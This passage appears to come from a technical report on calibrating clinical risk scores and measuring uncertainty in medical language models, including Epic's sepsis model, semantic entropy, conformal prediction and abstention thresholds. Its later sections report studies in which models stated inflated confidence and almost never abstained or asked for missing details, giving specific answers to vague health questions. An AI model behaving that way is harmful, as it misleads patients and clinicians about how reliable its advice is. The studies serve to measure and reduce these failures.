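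Hospitals also use different laboratory test kits, and referral and treatment habits change who arrives and how ill they are. *Overfitting* is a fault in the model itself. A model too complex for its data picks up chance patterns, which makes its predictions too extreme for new patients. A change of setting can also make a score underestimate risk. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* reports that at a Dutch teaching hospital, where researchers tested a score meant for family doctors, 40% to 50% more patients had sepsis than the score predicted. The score's discrimination was good, with an AUROC of at least 0.80.

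Such errors can change the treatment of many people. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues compare two models of heart disease risk that were tested on 2 million people in the UK and had almost identical AUROCs, 0.771 and 0.776. At a risk threshold of 20%, the well-calibrated model selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the other, which overstated risk, selected 206.

### Correcting the score

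The usual corrections adjust the model's output without changing the model. The table shows how four of them change the risks in the 1,000-patient example.

| Method | 5% becomes | 20% becomes | 50% becomes | Local data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the intercept | 2.6% | 11.4% | 34.0% | Least: enough events for a stable O/E ratio |
| Logistic (Platt) scaling | 3.1% | 11.5% | 30.9% | More: enough events at both high and low risks |
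| Isotonic regression | 3.0% | 12.0% | 30.0% | Most: often 1,000 patients or more, with many events |
| Temperature scaling | 2.3% | 14.7% | 50.0% | Little: it estimates a single number |
| *Observed rate* | *3.0%* | *12.0%* | *30.0%* | |

*Shifting the intercept* adds the same number to every patient's log-odds, chosen so that the expected total matches the observed one. This is the right correction when the only difference is that the disease is rarer or more common than it was where the developer built the score. In the example, the number is −0.66, which roughly halves the odds. That brings the middle group below the 15% threshold and removes the 300 needless alerts.

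*Logistic scaling*, which machine-learning researchers call Platt scaling, also multiplies the log-odds by a second number, so it can correct risks that are too extreme. It uses the equation for the calibration slope, with the fitted α and β as the correction.

*Isotonic regression* assumes only that real risk never falls as the score rises, and it fits the step function of observed rates that best matches the data. It can correct any pattern of miscalibration consistent with that assumption, and it works even on scores that are not probabilities. But with few patients, it fits random variation in the sample.

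*Temperature scaling* divides every log-odds by one number, the temperature. Developers of neural networks use it to reduce overconfidence, because a temperature above 1 moves risks towards 50%. It suits this example badly because the highest-risk group, which has the largest error, has a predicted risk of 50%. The log-odds of 50% are zero, so dividing them by any temperature leaves that risk unchanged.

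If none of these is enough, the hospital or vendor can refit the whole model on local records, which takes far more data. None of the four conversions makes the score better at ranking patients.

A good correction can worsen common measures of accuracy. The ovarian tumour model described earlier had underestimated the risk of cancer, and 23% more women had a malignant tumour than it predicted. Van Calster and colleagues corrected it with logistic scaling. The corrected model missed fewer cancers at the 10% threshold but raised more false alarms. Its overall share of correct classifications fell, so a team that judged the correction by accuracy would have rejected it.

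The hospital must then test the corrected score on patients it did not use for the correction. On the original 1,000 patients, isotonic regression would have an ECE of zero, because it returns the rates observed in those same patients. The hospital could, for example, fit the correction on records from January to June and test it on those from July to December. It must also repeat the check after release.

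### How Epic's sepsis model changed

Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the first large independent test of Epic's sepsis model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They examined 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, and its calibration was poor. With the alert threshold set at a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis.

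The study also examined what the model would have added to the doctors' own judgment. Among the 2,552 cases, the model flagged only 183 (7%) in which the patient had not received antibiotics promptly.

According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would have missed all the same cases and probably more.

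In 2022, Epic released a second version. Wong and colleagues, in their 2026 study, suggest several reasons for the first version's poor results, including its use of antibiotics as a predictor, since a doctor who orders them often already suspects an infection. The second version uses a different kind of model, trained on a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can retrain it on its own records. At four health systems, with both versions set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the second version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still running the first version, while 95 ran the second.

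Dutta and colleagues at Mass General Brigham found the model poorly calibrated even after the hospital had retrained it on about 250,000 local encounters, so its score was still not a usable probability. Among patients who reached a score of 9 or more, 11% had sepsis. A hospital that wants to show staff a percentage therefore needs its own conversion from score to risk, and with this many patients isotonic regression could provide one.

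That conversion would hold for only one definition of sepsis. If the hospital calibrated the score perfectly to the training definition and then used it to predict sepsis as US hospital quality reports define it, the O/E ratio would be 0.41.

### Right on average, wrong for a subgroup

Suppose the hospital in the 1,000-patient example corrects its score so that the 300 patients in the middle group have a stated risk of 12%. Of the 150 who are under 65, 12 (8%) have the condition, and of the 150 who are older, 24 (16%) do. The average is right and the calibration plot looks perfect, but the score flags none of the older patients, even though their risk is above the 15% threshold.

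Sepsis alerts at Tufts were also correct more often for younger patients than for older ones. Tuttle and colleagues used the same alert threshold, a score of 25, for all ages. Among patients under 34 who triggered an alert, 22.9% had sepsis, compared with 13.7% of those over 69, although sepsis was ten times as common in the older group. The model gave high scores to about a third of the older patients who did not have sepsis. It missed about two-thirds of the sepsis cases in the younger group, compared with a third in the older group. The 22.9% figure is based on only about 80 alerts, so the true rate could be from 15% to 33%.

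Fairness audits often don't test whether a score is calibrated within each group. Wong and colleagues compared the second version's AUROC and typical scores by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no group with disproportionately poor results once they considered how common sepsis was. But a score can have the same AUROC in two groups even if a value of 30 means a 10% risk in one and a 20% risk in the other. Detecting that difference requires a separate calibration plot for each group.

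A hospital cannot reliably check calibration in very small groups of patients. Van Calster and colleagues consider it practically impossible for a score to give correct risks for every combination of patient characteristics, and suggest plotting calibration for subgroups chosen in advance. In small subgroups, even a perfectly calibrated score can look miscalibrated. If it predicts 20 events, chance can put the O/E ratio anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.4. If a miscalibrated subgroup has enough events, the hospital can give it its own intercept or ask the vendor to add the missing predictor.

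For a risk score tied to a treatment threshold, calibration within each group should take priority over equal error rates across groups. The threshold reflects the harms of treating and of not treating, and a patient whose real risk is above it should get the treatment regardless of group. Some people would instead define fairness as equal error rates, so that healthy patients in every group face the same chance of a false alarm. But when a disease is more common in one group, no imperfect score can be calibrated in both groups and also have equal rates of false alarms and missed cases.

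### Models that read clinical notes

Epic's model uses structured data such as blood pressure and lab results. Others use doctors' notes. To build one, a developer adds a classifier to a language model trained on medical text. The classifier turns each note into a probability, such as the patient's chance of dying within seven days of discharge. Unlike a chatbot's stated confidence, this probability can go through all the checks above.

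Training a language model for such a task often makes it overconfident. *CURA* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds two penalties to the training to counter this. The first compares the model's uncertainty about each patient with its error, and is largest for confident mistakes. The second pulls the prediction towards the outcome rate among the 100 or 200 patients with the most similar notes. If 20 of 200 similar patients died, it pulls the predicted risk of death towards 10%. The pull is strongest where similar patients had mixed outcomes.

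They tested the method on five outcomes in MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records. For death within seven days of discharge, it cut the Brier score from 0.032 to 0.015 and raised the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.89. They also tried two established methods, which Chen and colleagues had applied to clinical predictions in 2025. Averaging several separately trained classifiers reduced the Brier score only to 0.029. Averaging repeated runs with parts of the network randomly switched off worsened it slightly, to 0.034.

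These gains are less impressive against a simple baseline. Only 0.88% of the patients died within seven days, so assigning every patient a risk of 0.88% would have produced a Brier score of 0.0087, which is better than CURA's. The same is true of the other four outcomes. A likely cause is that training gave extra weight to rare events, which pushes predicted risks above the real ones.

Wang and colleagues also report that CURA reduced "false reassurance" for four of the five outcomes. They count a patient as falsely reassured if the event occurred after the model gave both a low risk and a low uncertainty. But they calculate the uncertainty from the risk, so in practice the two conditions amount to a predicted risk below about 1.3%. A model could score better on this measure just by raising every patient's predicted risk.

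Shifting the intercept would correct risks that are consistently too high, and it needs only the model's outputs, whereas CURA needs access to the model's internal workings. Wang and colleagues did not compare CURA with an intercept shift, logistic scaling or temperature scaling. A hospital considering CURA should first try these three methods on the ordinary model.

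## Getting an uncertainty estimate from a language model

A hospital can compare a sepsis score with outcomes and correct it because the score is a number. A diagnostic assistant returns text, so some method must turn the model's uncertainty into a number before anyone can check the calibration of its answers.

The model calculates a probability for each word as it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text. But the result depends heavily on length. If every word has a probability of 90%, a 12-word answer has a probability of 28% and a 24-word answer 8%, even if both name pneumonia. The probability that the model names pneumonia is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that name it, and there are too many to list.

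Developers therefore estimate uncertainty indirectly. The table compares six methods by cost and the model access they require. Access matters because many deployers can use the model only through a vendor's interface, which may return only text.

| Method | Model calls per answer | Works with text output alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 1 | No, the interface must report probabilities |
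| Verbalized confidence | 1 or 2 | Yes |
| Agreement among repeated answers | About 10 | Yes |
| Semantic entropy | About 10, plus calls to compare meanings | Yes, in a simplified form |
| Second model as judge | 2 | Yes |
| Signals in the written reasoning | 1 | Only if the developer shows the reasoning |

In this section, the AUROC measures how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones.

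### Token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to each *token*, the word or piece of a word it adds at each step. The simplest method is to ask the model a multiple-choice question, have it reply with one letter, and read the probability of that letter. With a one-letter answer, the probability isn't split among different wordings or lowered by the answer's length, as it can be with whole sentences.

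*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The study recorded the probability each model gave to the letter of its answer and also asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.71 to 0.87 for the letter's probability but only 0.51 to 0.70 for the stated rating. For the best model, GPT-4o, 98% of the answers above the best cut-off were right, compared with 66% of those below it. That cut-off was so close to 100% that an answer with a probability of 99% fell below it.

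The method works much worse on longer answers. Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, had ten openly available models write full answers to clinical questions and averaged the probabilities of all the words in each answer. This average was poor at discrimination and calibration, probably because most words in an explanation have little to do with whether the diagnosis is right.

The other obstacle is access to token probabilities. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and Gemini models because their interfaces did not report these probabilities at the time. A deployer can get probabilities by running the finished answer through a separate open model, but *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these measure the second model's uncertainty.

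### Verbalized confidence

The deployer can ask the model to rate its confidence in the same reply as its answer, or in a second call that shows it the answer. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) used two calls to test six models on 100 exam questions from each of 20 specialties. The average expected calibration error (ECE), the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, ranged from 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.127 for GPT-4o.

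Those gaps are fairly small, but as with Epic's sepsis score, a low ECE does not make the ratings useful. GPT-5 answered 91% of the questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.063, but giving every answer a rating of 91 would have produced a lower ECE.

Confidence ratings are of little use when they barely vary. The models that Bentegeac and colleagues tested gave ratings in multiples of five, typically above 80, whether the answer was right or wrong. Ratings have also been uninformative in psychiatric triage, as a later section describes. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), changing the prompt does not reliably remove overconfidence, though combining stated confidence with repeated sampling can help.

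### Agreement among repeated answers

Because a language model's output is partly random, a deployer can ask the same question ten times and count how often the most common answer appears. If eight of the ten answers are "pneumonia", the agreement is 80%.

*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compares an answer's share of repeated replies with the model's stated confidence in it. Each of four models answered 94 quiz cases from a Korean medical society 20 times. Each case had images, a line or two of patient history and five possible answers. The paper also tests a combined score, which multiplies an answer's share by its average stated confidence. An answer given in 12 of the 20 replies with an average confidence of 80% scores 0.6 × 80 = 48. The table gives the AUROCs.

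| Model | Stated confidence, first reply | Agreement | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Han and colleagues favour the combined score, but the evidence for it is weak. They devised and tested it on the same 94 cases, and its lead over agreement is well within the margin of error. It also had the lowest ECE for three of the four models, but multiplying two numbers below 1 always gives a score lower than either, which helps any overconfident model. Logistic scaling might have done the same. The clearest result is that Gemini-3-Pro's agreement was informative even though its first stated confidence was almost useless.

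The main drawback of asking repeatedly is the time and money it takes. GPT-5 took 71 seconds to answer a case once and about 16 minutes to answer it ten times. A hospital could save time by sending all ten requests simultaneously, but it would still pay for each one. Han and colleagues found that about ten repeats were enough for stable results.

### Semantic entropy

Counting identical answers works for multiple-choice letters but not for free text, where "pulmonary embolism" and "a blood clot in the lung" are the same diagnosis. *Semantic entropy* groups the answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe three steps:

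1. Ask the model the same question about ten times.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A language model makes this judgment, and a small one can do it.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of spread.

In the full version, the third step uses token probabilities. The simplified version needs only the text of the answers, because it treats each group's share of the answers as its probability. Farquhar and colleagues found that the simplified version performed about as well.

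Suppose an assistant gives ten answers about a patient with chest pain and breathlessness, and the answers fall into three groups. The entropy is the sum of −p × ln p over the groups, where p is a group's share of the answers and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Meaning | Answers | Share (p) | −p × ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Heart failure | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
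| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The semantic entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing, and ln 10, or 2.30, if they named ten different diseases. A program that compared exact wordings would also get 2.30 if all ten sentences were worded differently, even if they all meant pneumonia.

Entropy is not a probability, and papers convert it into a confidence score in different ways. *HalluScan* (2026) divides it by the largest value possible for the number of answers, here 2.30, and subtracts the result from 1, which gives a confidence of 0.61. *Calibrated?* (2026), which used questions with four options, divides by ln 4 instead, so the same split would give 0.35. A deployer therefore has to compare the score with actual accuracy before showing it as a percentage.

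Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, Farquhar and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy and 0.69 for entropy calculated without grouping by meaning. Most of the errors in semantic entropy come from the grouping. In one of their examples, the program put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups and so treated a consistent answer as doubtful. The same could happen with "pneumonia" and "bacterial pneumonia", because "bacterial pneumonia" implies "pneumonia" but not the reverse. If three of the six pneumonia answers said "bacterial", the entropy would rise from 0.90 to 1.31, although a doctor might see no real disagreement.

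Longer texts take far more computation to check. Farquhar and colleagues split a text into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. A discharge summary with 20 claims would need at least 60 extra answers. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes a variant that needs less computation because it estimates semantic entropy from the model's internal activity in a single run, but it requires access to that activity. *Reverse Probing* (2026) reports that no existing uncertainty method was designed for clinical summaries.

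### A second model as judge

A deployer can also send the question and the answer to a second model and ask whether the answer is right. Suppose an assistant gets 10 of 100 answers wrong, and the second model flags 7 of those 10 and 9 of the 90 correct ones. Doctors then have 16 flagged answers to review. Of the 84 that pass, 3 are wrong, which is an error rate of under 4%, compared with 10% for all 100 answers.

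That works only if the judge makes different mistakes from the assistant. If both models learned the same outdated guideline, the judge will approve the error. A model that judges its own work is more exposed to this problem. Farquhar and colleagues showed models several of their own answers and asked whether the main answer was true. The AUROC was 0.70, compared with 0.79 for semantic entropy.

Judges may be more reliable on narrower questions. *Green Shielding* (2026) uses one to flag answers that state that the diagnosis is uncertain because information is missing. A deployer could audit thousands of answers this way, but would still have to check whether the stated doubt was justified.

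### Signals in the written reasoning

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. Testoni and Calixto noticed that this reasoning often contained self-directed questions, or the word "Wait" before a change of direction. For two such models, they counted the words and word pieces, the self-directed questions and the uses of "Wait" in the reasoning. They then used 40% of the questions they had put to the models to fit a simple formula that predicts from these three counts whether the answer is right, and tested it on the rest. The formula did nearly as well as semantic entropy and needed only one call to the model per answer.

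The formula does not carry over from one model to another. Longer reasoning was associated with wrong answers in both models, but more frequent use of "Wait" was associated with wrong answers in DeepSeek-R1-70B and slightly associated with right answers in s1.1-32B. A deployer would have to refit the formula for each model, and probably after each update, using questions with known answers. The deployer would also need to see the model's reasoning, which Testoni and Calixto could not see for the OpenAI models they tested.

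### Results differ by specialty and question type

Testoni and Calixto ran the broadest of these comparisons, using 1,810 exam questions from 11 specialties, including cardiology, paediatrics, clinical psychology and speech-language pathology. They sorted the questions into six types: diagnosis, treatment, diagnostic test, definition, procedure and other. Semantic entropy was the best method overall. However, they grouped answers by the option selected, so their result does not test the harder step of grouping free text by meaning.

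A model's accuracy was a poor predictor of the quality of its uncertainty estimates. In one run, the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, answered 42% of the questions correctly, but its semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.87, a higher score than most of the larger models achieved. On questions about procedures, the most accurate model had the worst calibration and discrimination.

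The same model's estimates also varied between specialties. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4.1.

| Specialty | Accuracy | AUROC of semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical psychology | 94% | 0.95 |
| Cardiology | 89% | 0.90 |
| Gastroenterology | 90% | 0.75 |
| Clinical laboratory science | 93% | 0.71 |
| Speech-language pathology | 31% | 0.50 |

A hospital that tested GPT-4.1 only in cardiology would conclude that semantic entropy finds most errors. In gastroenterology, the model was just as accurate, but its uncertainty estimates looked much less useful. Some of that gap may be due to chance, because the model gave only about 15 wrong answers in each specialty. The speech-language result, an AUROC of 0.50, is statistically more solid. It means that if the hospital sent the least certain fifth of answers to a specialist, that fifth would contain only about a fifth of the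 errors. However, all the models scored close to chance in this specialty, so the answer key may be faulty.

Boie and colleagues found a similar spread in the calibration of stated confidence, with an average ECE of 0.041 for skin disease and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. *Calibrated?* reports that mentions of a patient's sexual orientation and religion also distort both accuracy and confidence.

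A deployer therefore needs separate results for each specialty and type of question in the intended use. The test has to be large enough to include wrong answers, since the estimate is supposed to help identify them. If a model is right 90% of the time, 300 questions in a specialty will yield about 30 errors. A deployer without these results should not rely on the confidence score to decide which answers a doctor checks.

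### A model that is consistently wrong looks certain

Agreement and semantic entropy measure whether the model gives the same answer each time, not whether the answer is right. If the patient in the earlier example has an embolism and the assistant answers "pneumonia" ten times out of ten, the agreement is 100% and the entropy is 0. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method detects errors that change from one attempt to the next, but not those that a model repeats because it learned something false or makes the same reasoning mistake each time.

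Language models often repeat the same errors on medical questions. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* tested models on problems that call for flexible thinking. The best performers, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, had low accuracy, but they repeated their answers so often that confidence scores based on agreement were far too high. Han and colleagues saw signs of the same problem in Gemini-3-Pro. Taking the most common of 20 answers got 68 of 94 cases right, two fewer than using the first answer. They attribute this partly to the model repeating its mistakes.

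Repeating the question more times cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time. A deployer can instead check how often unanimous answers are right. If answers on which all ten repeats agree are right only 85% of the time, the screen should show 85%. This makes the displayed confidence correct on average but does not identify which unanimous answers are wrong. Finding those requires information from outside the model, such as a current guideline, a test result or a doctor's judgment.

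### Missing patient information and gaps in the model's knowledge

A split of six, three and one can have different causes. The case summary may leave out a scan that would settle whether the patient has an embolism, and the assistant should then ask for the result. Or the summary may be complete, but the patient has a rare disease that hardly appeared in the model's training data. More tests may not help the model then, and the case should go to someone who knows the disease.

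Researchers usually divide uncertainty into *epistemic*, which comes from a lack of knowledge, and *aleatoric*, which no further information can remove. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the toss of a fair coin as an example of aleatoric uncertainty. These terms do not fit the clinical distinction neatly, because a missing scan and a gap in training both cause epistemic uncertainty. A case can also be truly ambiguous, as when the evidence supports two treatments equally well. Semantic entropy does not distinguish between any of these causes.

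Clinicians want the system to respond differently depending on why it is uncertain. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 US prescribers about what an AI prescribing system should show when it passes them an uncertain case. If the evidence supported several treatments, they preferred a summary of the competing options. If the system had seen too few similar patients, their preference shifted towards no recommendation. The survey did not test whether either display improves prescribing.

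One way to tell the causes apart is to vary the information the model receives. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, did this with records of emergency admissions for four abdominal diseases. They made several versions of each case, all with the patient's history but with different combinations of examination, imaging and laboratory results. They had the model answer each version repeatedly and used its success rate to judge whether the information was sufficient, because the same record can be enough for one model and not for another.

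Their work shows why ordinary calibration is not enough here. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time with blood results and 50% of the time without them, in equal numbers of cases, and always states 70% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated on average, but a doctor cannot use its stated confidence to decide whether to order the blood test.

Li and colleagues then trained models to predict their own success rate before answering. For the model Kimi K2.6, training cut the Brier score on the emergency cases from 0.219 to 0.105. Logistic scaling alone lowered it to 0.124, so most of the improvement did not require retraining. But scaling left the AUROC at 0.69, while training raised it to 0.84. A deployer that uses a model only through an interface usually cannot train it this way.

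Asking a model to be cautious is no substitute for an uncertainty estimate. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) took 500 exam questions and added warnings that some details might be missing. Confidence hardly changed, which they consider a failure. But the questions were as complete as before and accuracy hardly changed either, so a well-calibrated model should have kept its confidence the same.

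In their second experiment, which had more worrying results, they removed the correct option from each question and added "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The five models chose that option in only 16% to 38% of cases. GPT-5 chose it 19% of the time, though its average stated confidence fell from 81% to 69%. The wording made the test harsher than it should have been, because the patient's details were all still included and "none of the above" would have been more accurate. Even so, the models usually picked a wrong answer when they could have avoided it.

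A deployer can run a fairer version of this test through any interface. The deployer takes past cases with known diagnoses, removes the blood results from a copy of each, and has the assistant answer both versions. If accuracy falls but confidence does not, the assistant's confidence does not account for missing information. Marking the gap may help. *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness* (2025) cites research in which models were better at spotting missing text when a placeholder stood in its place. A hospital could have its software write "blood count: not done" instead of leaving the line out, then repeat the test to see whether confidence falls.

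## Deciding when the system should answer, ask or hand over

A deployer that has an uncertainty estimate that separates right answers from wrong ones also needs a rule for acting on the estimate. Under the simplest rule, the system answers when its confidence is above a single threshold. Below the threshold, the right response depends on why the system is unsure and who is available to help.

| Action | When it fits | Example |
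|---|---|---|
| Answer | Confidence is above the threshold and the case is within the intended use | A diagnostic assistant puts pneumonia first on its list |
| Ask | The user can supply a fact that might change the advice | A chest-pain app asks whether the person has fainted |
| Abstain | The question is outside the intended use | The same app gets a question about a baby's rash and tells the parent where to ask instead |
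| Hand over | A person needs to decide, or the user is in crisis, however confident the system is | A nurse phones someone whose symptoms fit no clear pattern |

A question is worth asking only if the reply could change the advice. Suppose the chest-pain app sends people to the emergency department at a risk of 5% or more. If it estimates a risk of 4%, and fainting would raise that to 12%, it should ask whether the patient has fainted. If it estimates 40%, no likely reply would bring the risk below 5%, so asking would only delay care.

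### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a clinic tests an assistant on 1,000 past cases with known diagnoses. At one threshold, the assistant answers 700 of them (70%) and gets 14 wrong, an error rate of 2.0% among answered cases. A clinician must take the other 300. If the score ranks cases well, a stricter threshold lowers the error rate but leaves more cases for the clinician.

The 2.0% is only an estimate. A system with a true error rate of 3.1% would make 14 or fewer errors in about one such test in 20, so the 95% upper bound is about 3.1%. For *e* errors among *n* answered cases, the bound is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters *e* + 1 and *n* − *e*. The spreadsheet formula for this test is BETA.INV(0.95, 15, 686).

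The table shows the same invented test at five thresholds.

| Cases answered | Errors | Error rate | 95% upper bound | Cases left for a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 1.0% | 2.1% | 500 |
| 600 | 9 | 1.5% | 2.6% | 400 |
| 700 | 14 | 2.0% | 3.1% | 300 |
| 800 | 24 | 3.0% | 4.2% | 200 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 6.0% | 7.4% | 0 |

If the clinic will accept an error rate of up to 3%, it should choose the threshold at which the system answers 600 cases, because the upper bound on the error rate there is within 3%. At the threshold where the system answers 800, the estimated error rate is also within 3%, but the true rate is about as likely to be above 3% as below it.

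Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, prove that choosing the threshold by the upper bound keeps the error rate within the limit with a stated probability. The score only has to rank the cases, so it does not have to be a calibrated probability. The clinic has to fix the candidate thresholds before it sees the results, and it has to allow for trying several. It can split the 5% risk of a mistake among the five thresholds by using a 99% bound for each, but the threshold that answers 600 cases would then fail, with a bound of 3.1%. The clinic can instead start with the strictest threshold, loosen it one step at a time and stop at the first failure. The 95% bound is then enough, and the clinic can keep the threshold that answers 600 cases.

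Dong and Shinnou tested their method on general-knowledge questions, where a stricter limit meant the model could answer far fewer of them. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, got 12.5% of trivia questions wrong when it answered all of them. It could answer 83% of the questions with a limit of 10%, but only 39% with a limit of 5%. Sometimes no threshold passes, and the deployer then needs a better model, a better score or a clinician for every case.

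The clinic should confirm its choice on fresh cases, because a threshold that barely passes may have passed by chance. For a weaker model, Vicuna-13B, Dong and Shinnou randomly split the questions 100 times into a set for choosing the threshold and a set for testing it. With a 5% limit on the error rate, no threshold passed in 86 of the splits. In the other 14, a threshold passed, but the error rate on the test questions averaged 5.5%.

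In a confirmation test with 600 answered cases, the assistant can make up to 10 errors and the upper bound on its error rate will still be below 3%. If its true error rate is 1.5%, it has about a 70% chance of passing. Doubling the number of cases raises that chance to about 95%. The clinic should draw these cases from later months than the first set, so that the test also shows whether the threshold still works as patients change.

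### Conformal prediction step by step

A threshold makes the system give one answer or none. Conformal prediction lets it return several possible diagnoses, with a guarantee about how often the true one is among them. With 99 past cases and a target of 90%, the commonest version works like this:

1. Collect 99 cases with confirmed diagnoses that nobody used to build or adjust the assistant. These are the calibration cases.
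2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the assistant assigned to the true diagnosis. If the assistant gave the true diagnosis 70%, the score is 0.30. A high score means that the assistant thought the truth unlikely.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the 90th as the cut-off, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, return every diagnosis whose score is 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

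If the assistant gives a new patient a 55% probability of pneumonia, 30% of pulmonary embolism and 10% of heart failure, the set contains pneumonia and embolism.

The guarantee depends on the new patient resembling the 99 earlier ones. The score of that patient's true diagnosis is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. In 90 of those places, the score is no higher than the cut-off, so the set contains the true diagnosis. The guarantee holds even if the assistant's probabilities are badly calibrated, though the sets will then be larger than necessary.

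The 90% is an average over all the calibration samples the clinic might have drawn. With a single sample of 99 cases, the true rate will usually be between 85% and 94%, and with 999 cases, between 88% and 92%.

The guarantee fails if new patients differ from the calibration cases, as they might after a change of season, hospital or model. The confidence score may not reveal the difference. Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that models gave the same confidence scores to textbook cases and to patients unlike any they had been validated on. The deployer therefore needs a separate check that each case is within the intended use, such as a rule that rejects patients under 18.

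Even when the assumption holds, the sets can contain the true diagnosis for 90% of patients overall but for a much lower share of one group. Suppose a tenth of the clinic's patients are over 80. If the sets contain the true diagnosis for 94% of younger patients and 54% of those over 80, the overall rate is 90%. Such gaps are plausible, since Testoni and Calixto found that the reliability of uncertainty estimates depends on the specialty and the type of question. The clinic can calculate a separate cut-off for each group, but each group needs its own calibration cases.

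The guarantee also does not apply separately to patients whose set contains only one diagnosis. A clinic might let the assistant act alone on those patients and send the rest to a doctor. The true diagnosis could be missing from far more than 10% of the single-diagnosis sets if it is missing from few enough of the larger sets to keep the overall rate within 10%. The rule for acting alone needs its own error rate and upper bound, like any other threshold.

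#### When a set is too large to help

Suppose the assistant returns six diagnoses for a patient with chest pain: heart attack, pulmonary embolism, pneumonia, a torn aorta, acid reflux and a strained muscle. Most doctors would have thought of all six already, and the set rules out nothing dangerous and suggests no next step. The set is worse for a patient using an app alone, because it mixes trivial causes with deadly ones and gives no advice.

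A set of six diseases can still be useful if all six call for the same scan, or if it leaves out a dangerous disease that the doctor was considering. Otherwise the system should ask for more information or hand the case over. A deployer can set a maximum set size, such as three, and should report how often the system exceeds it. The guarantee alone does little to ensure that the sets are useful, because a system could meet it by listing every known disease for 90% of patients and none for the rest.

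### How often language models hold back

Instead of setting a threshold, a deployer could let the model decline when it is unsure, but in tests models have used that option too rarely. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) removed essential details from medical exam questions and added an option to abstain. Human reviewers judged that abstaining was right for 78% of the questions in a sample. The model abstained on only 13% of the questions where reviewers thought it should. When it did abstain, it was right 71% of the time.

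The percentages fit a sample of only 49 questions, with seven abstentions, so the 13% could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 28%. The wider results, from many models, support the same conclusion. Larger models did little better, and neither worked examples nor step-by-step reasoning helped much. Machcha and colleagues also measured uncertainty by the size of conformal sets. Removing the details enlarged the sets much less than adding the abstention option did. Part of that difference may arise because an extra option gives the set more possible members. Still, a deployer cannot rely on set size to detect missing information.

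In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) removed the correct answer from medical exam questions, added the option "I abstain" and described the choice as critical to safety. The models rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question and left only the answer options.

Telling a model to abstain if unsure helps somewhat. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on questions with no correct option. The models chose an option about 70% of the time. With that instruction, the rate fell to 48%. Grok 3 improved most, from 75% to 29% on US exam questions, but it also got more of the answerable questions wrong.

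Handler and colleagues also tested the five models on realistic health questions and used other language models to grade the replies. On vague questions with no sign of danger, the models gave specific guidance in 73% to 96% of cases where doctors thought more context was needed. One patient described recurring hand tremors and little else, and Grok 3 replied with a detailed list of possible causes. On vague questions that did contain a warning sign, the failure rate was 5% to 36%. A deployer that tests only on emergencies will miss most of these failures.

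#### Asking and deferring as separate choices

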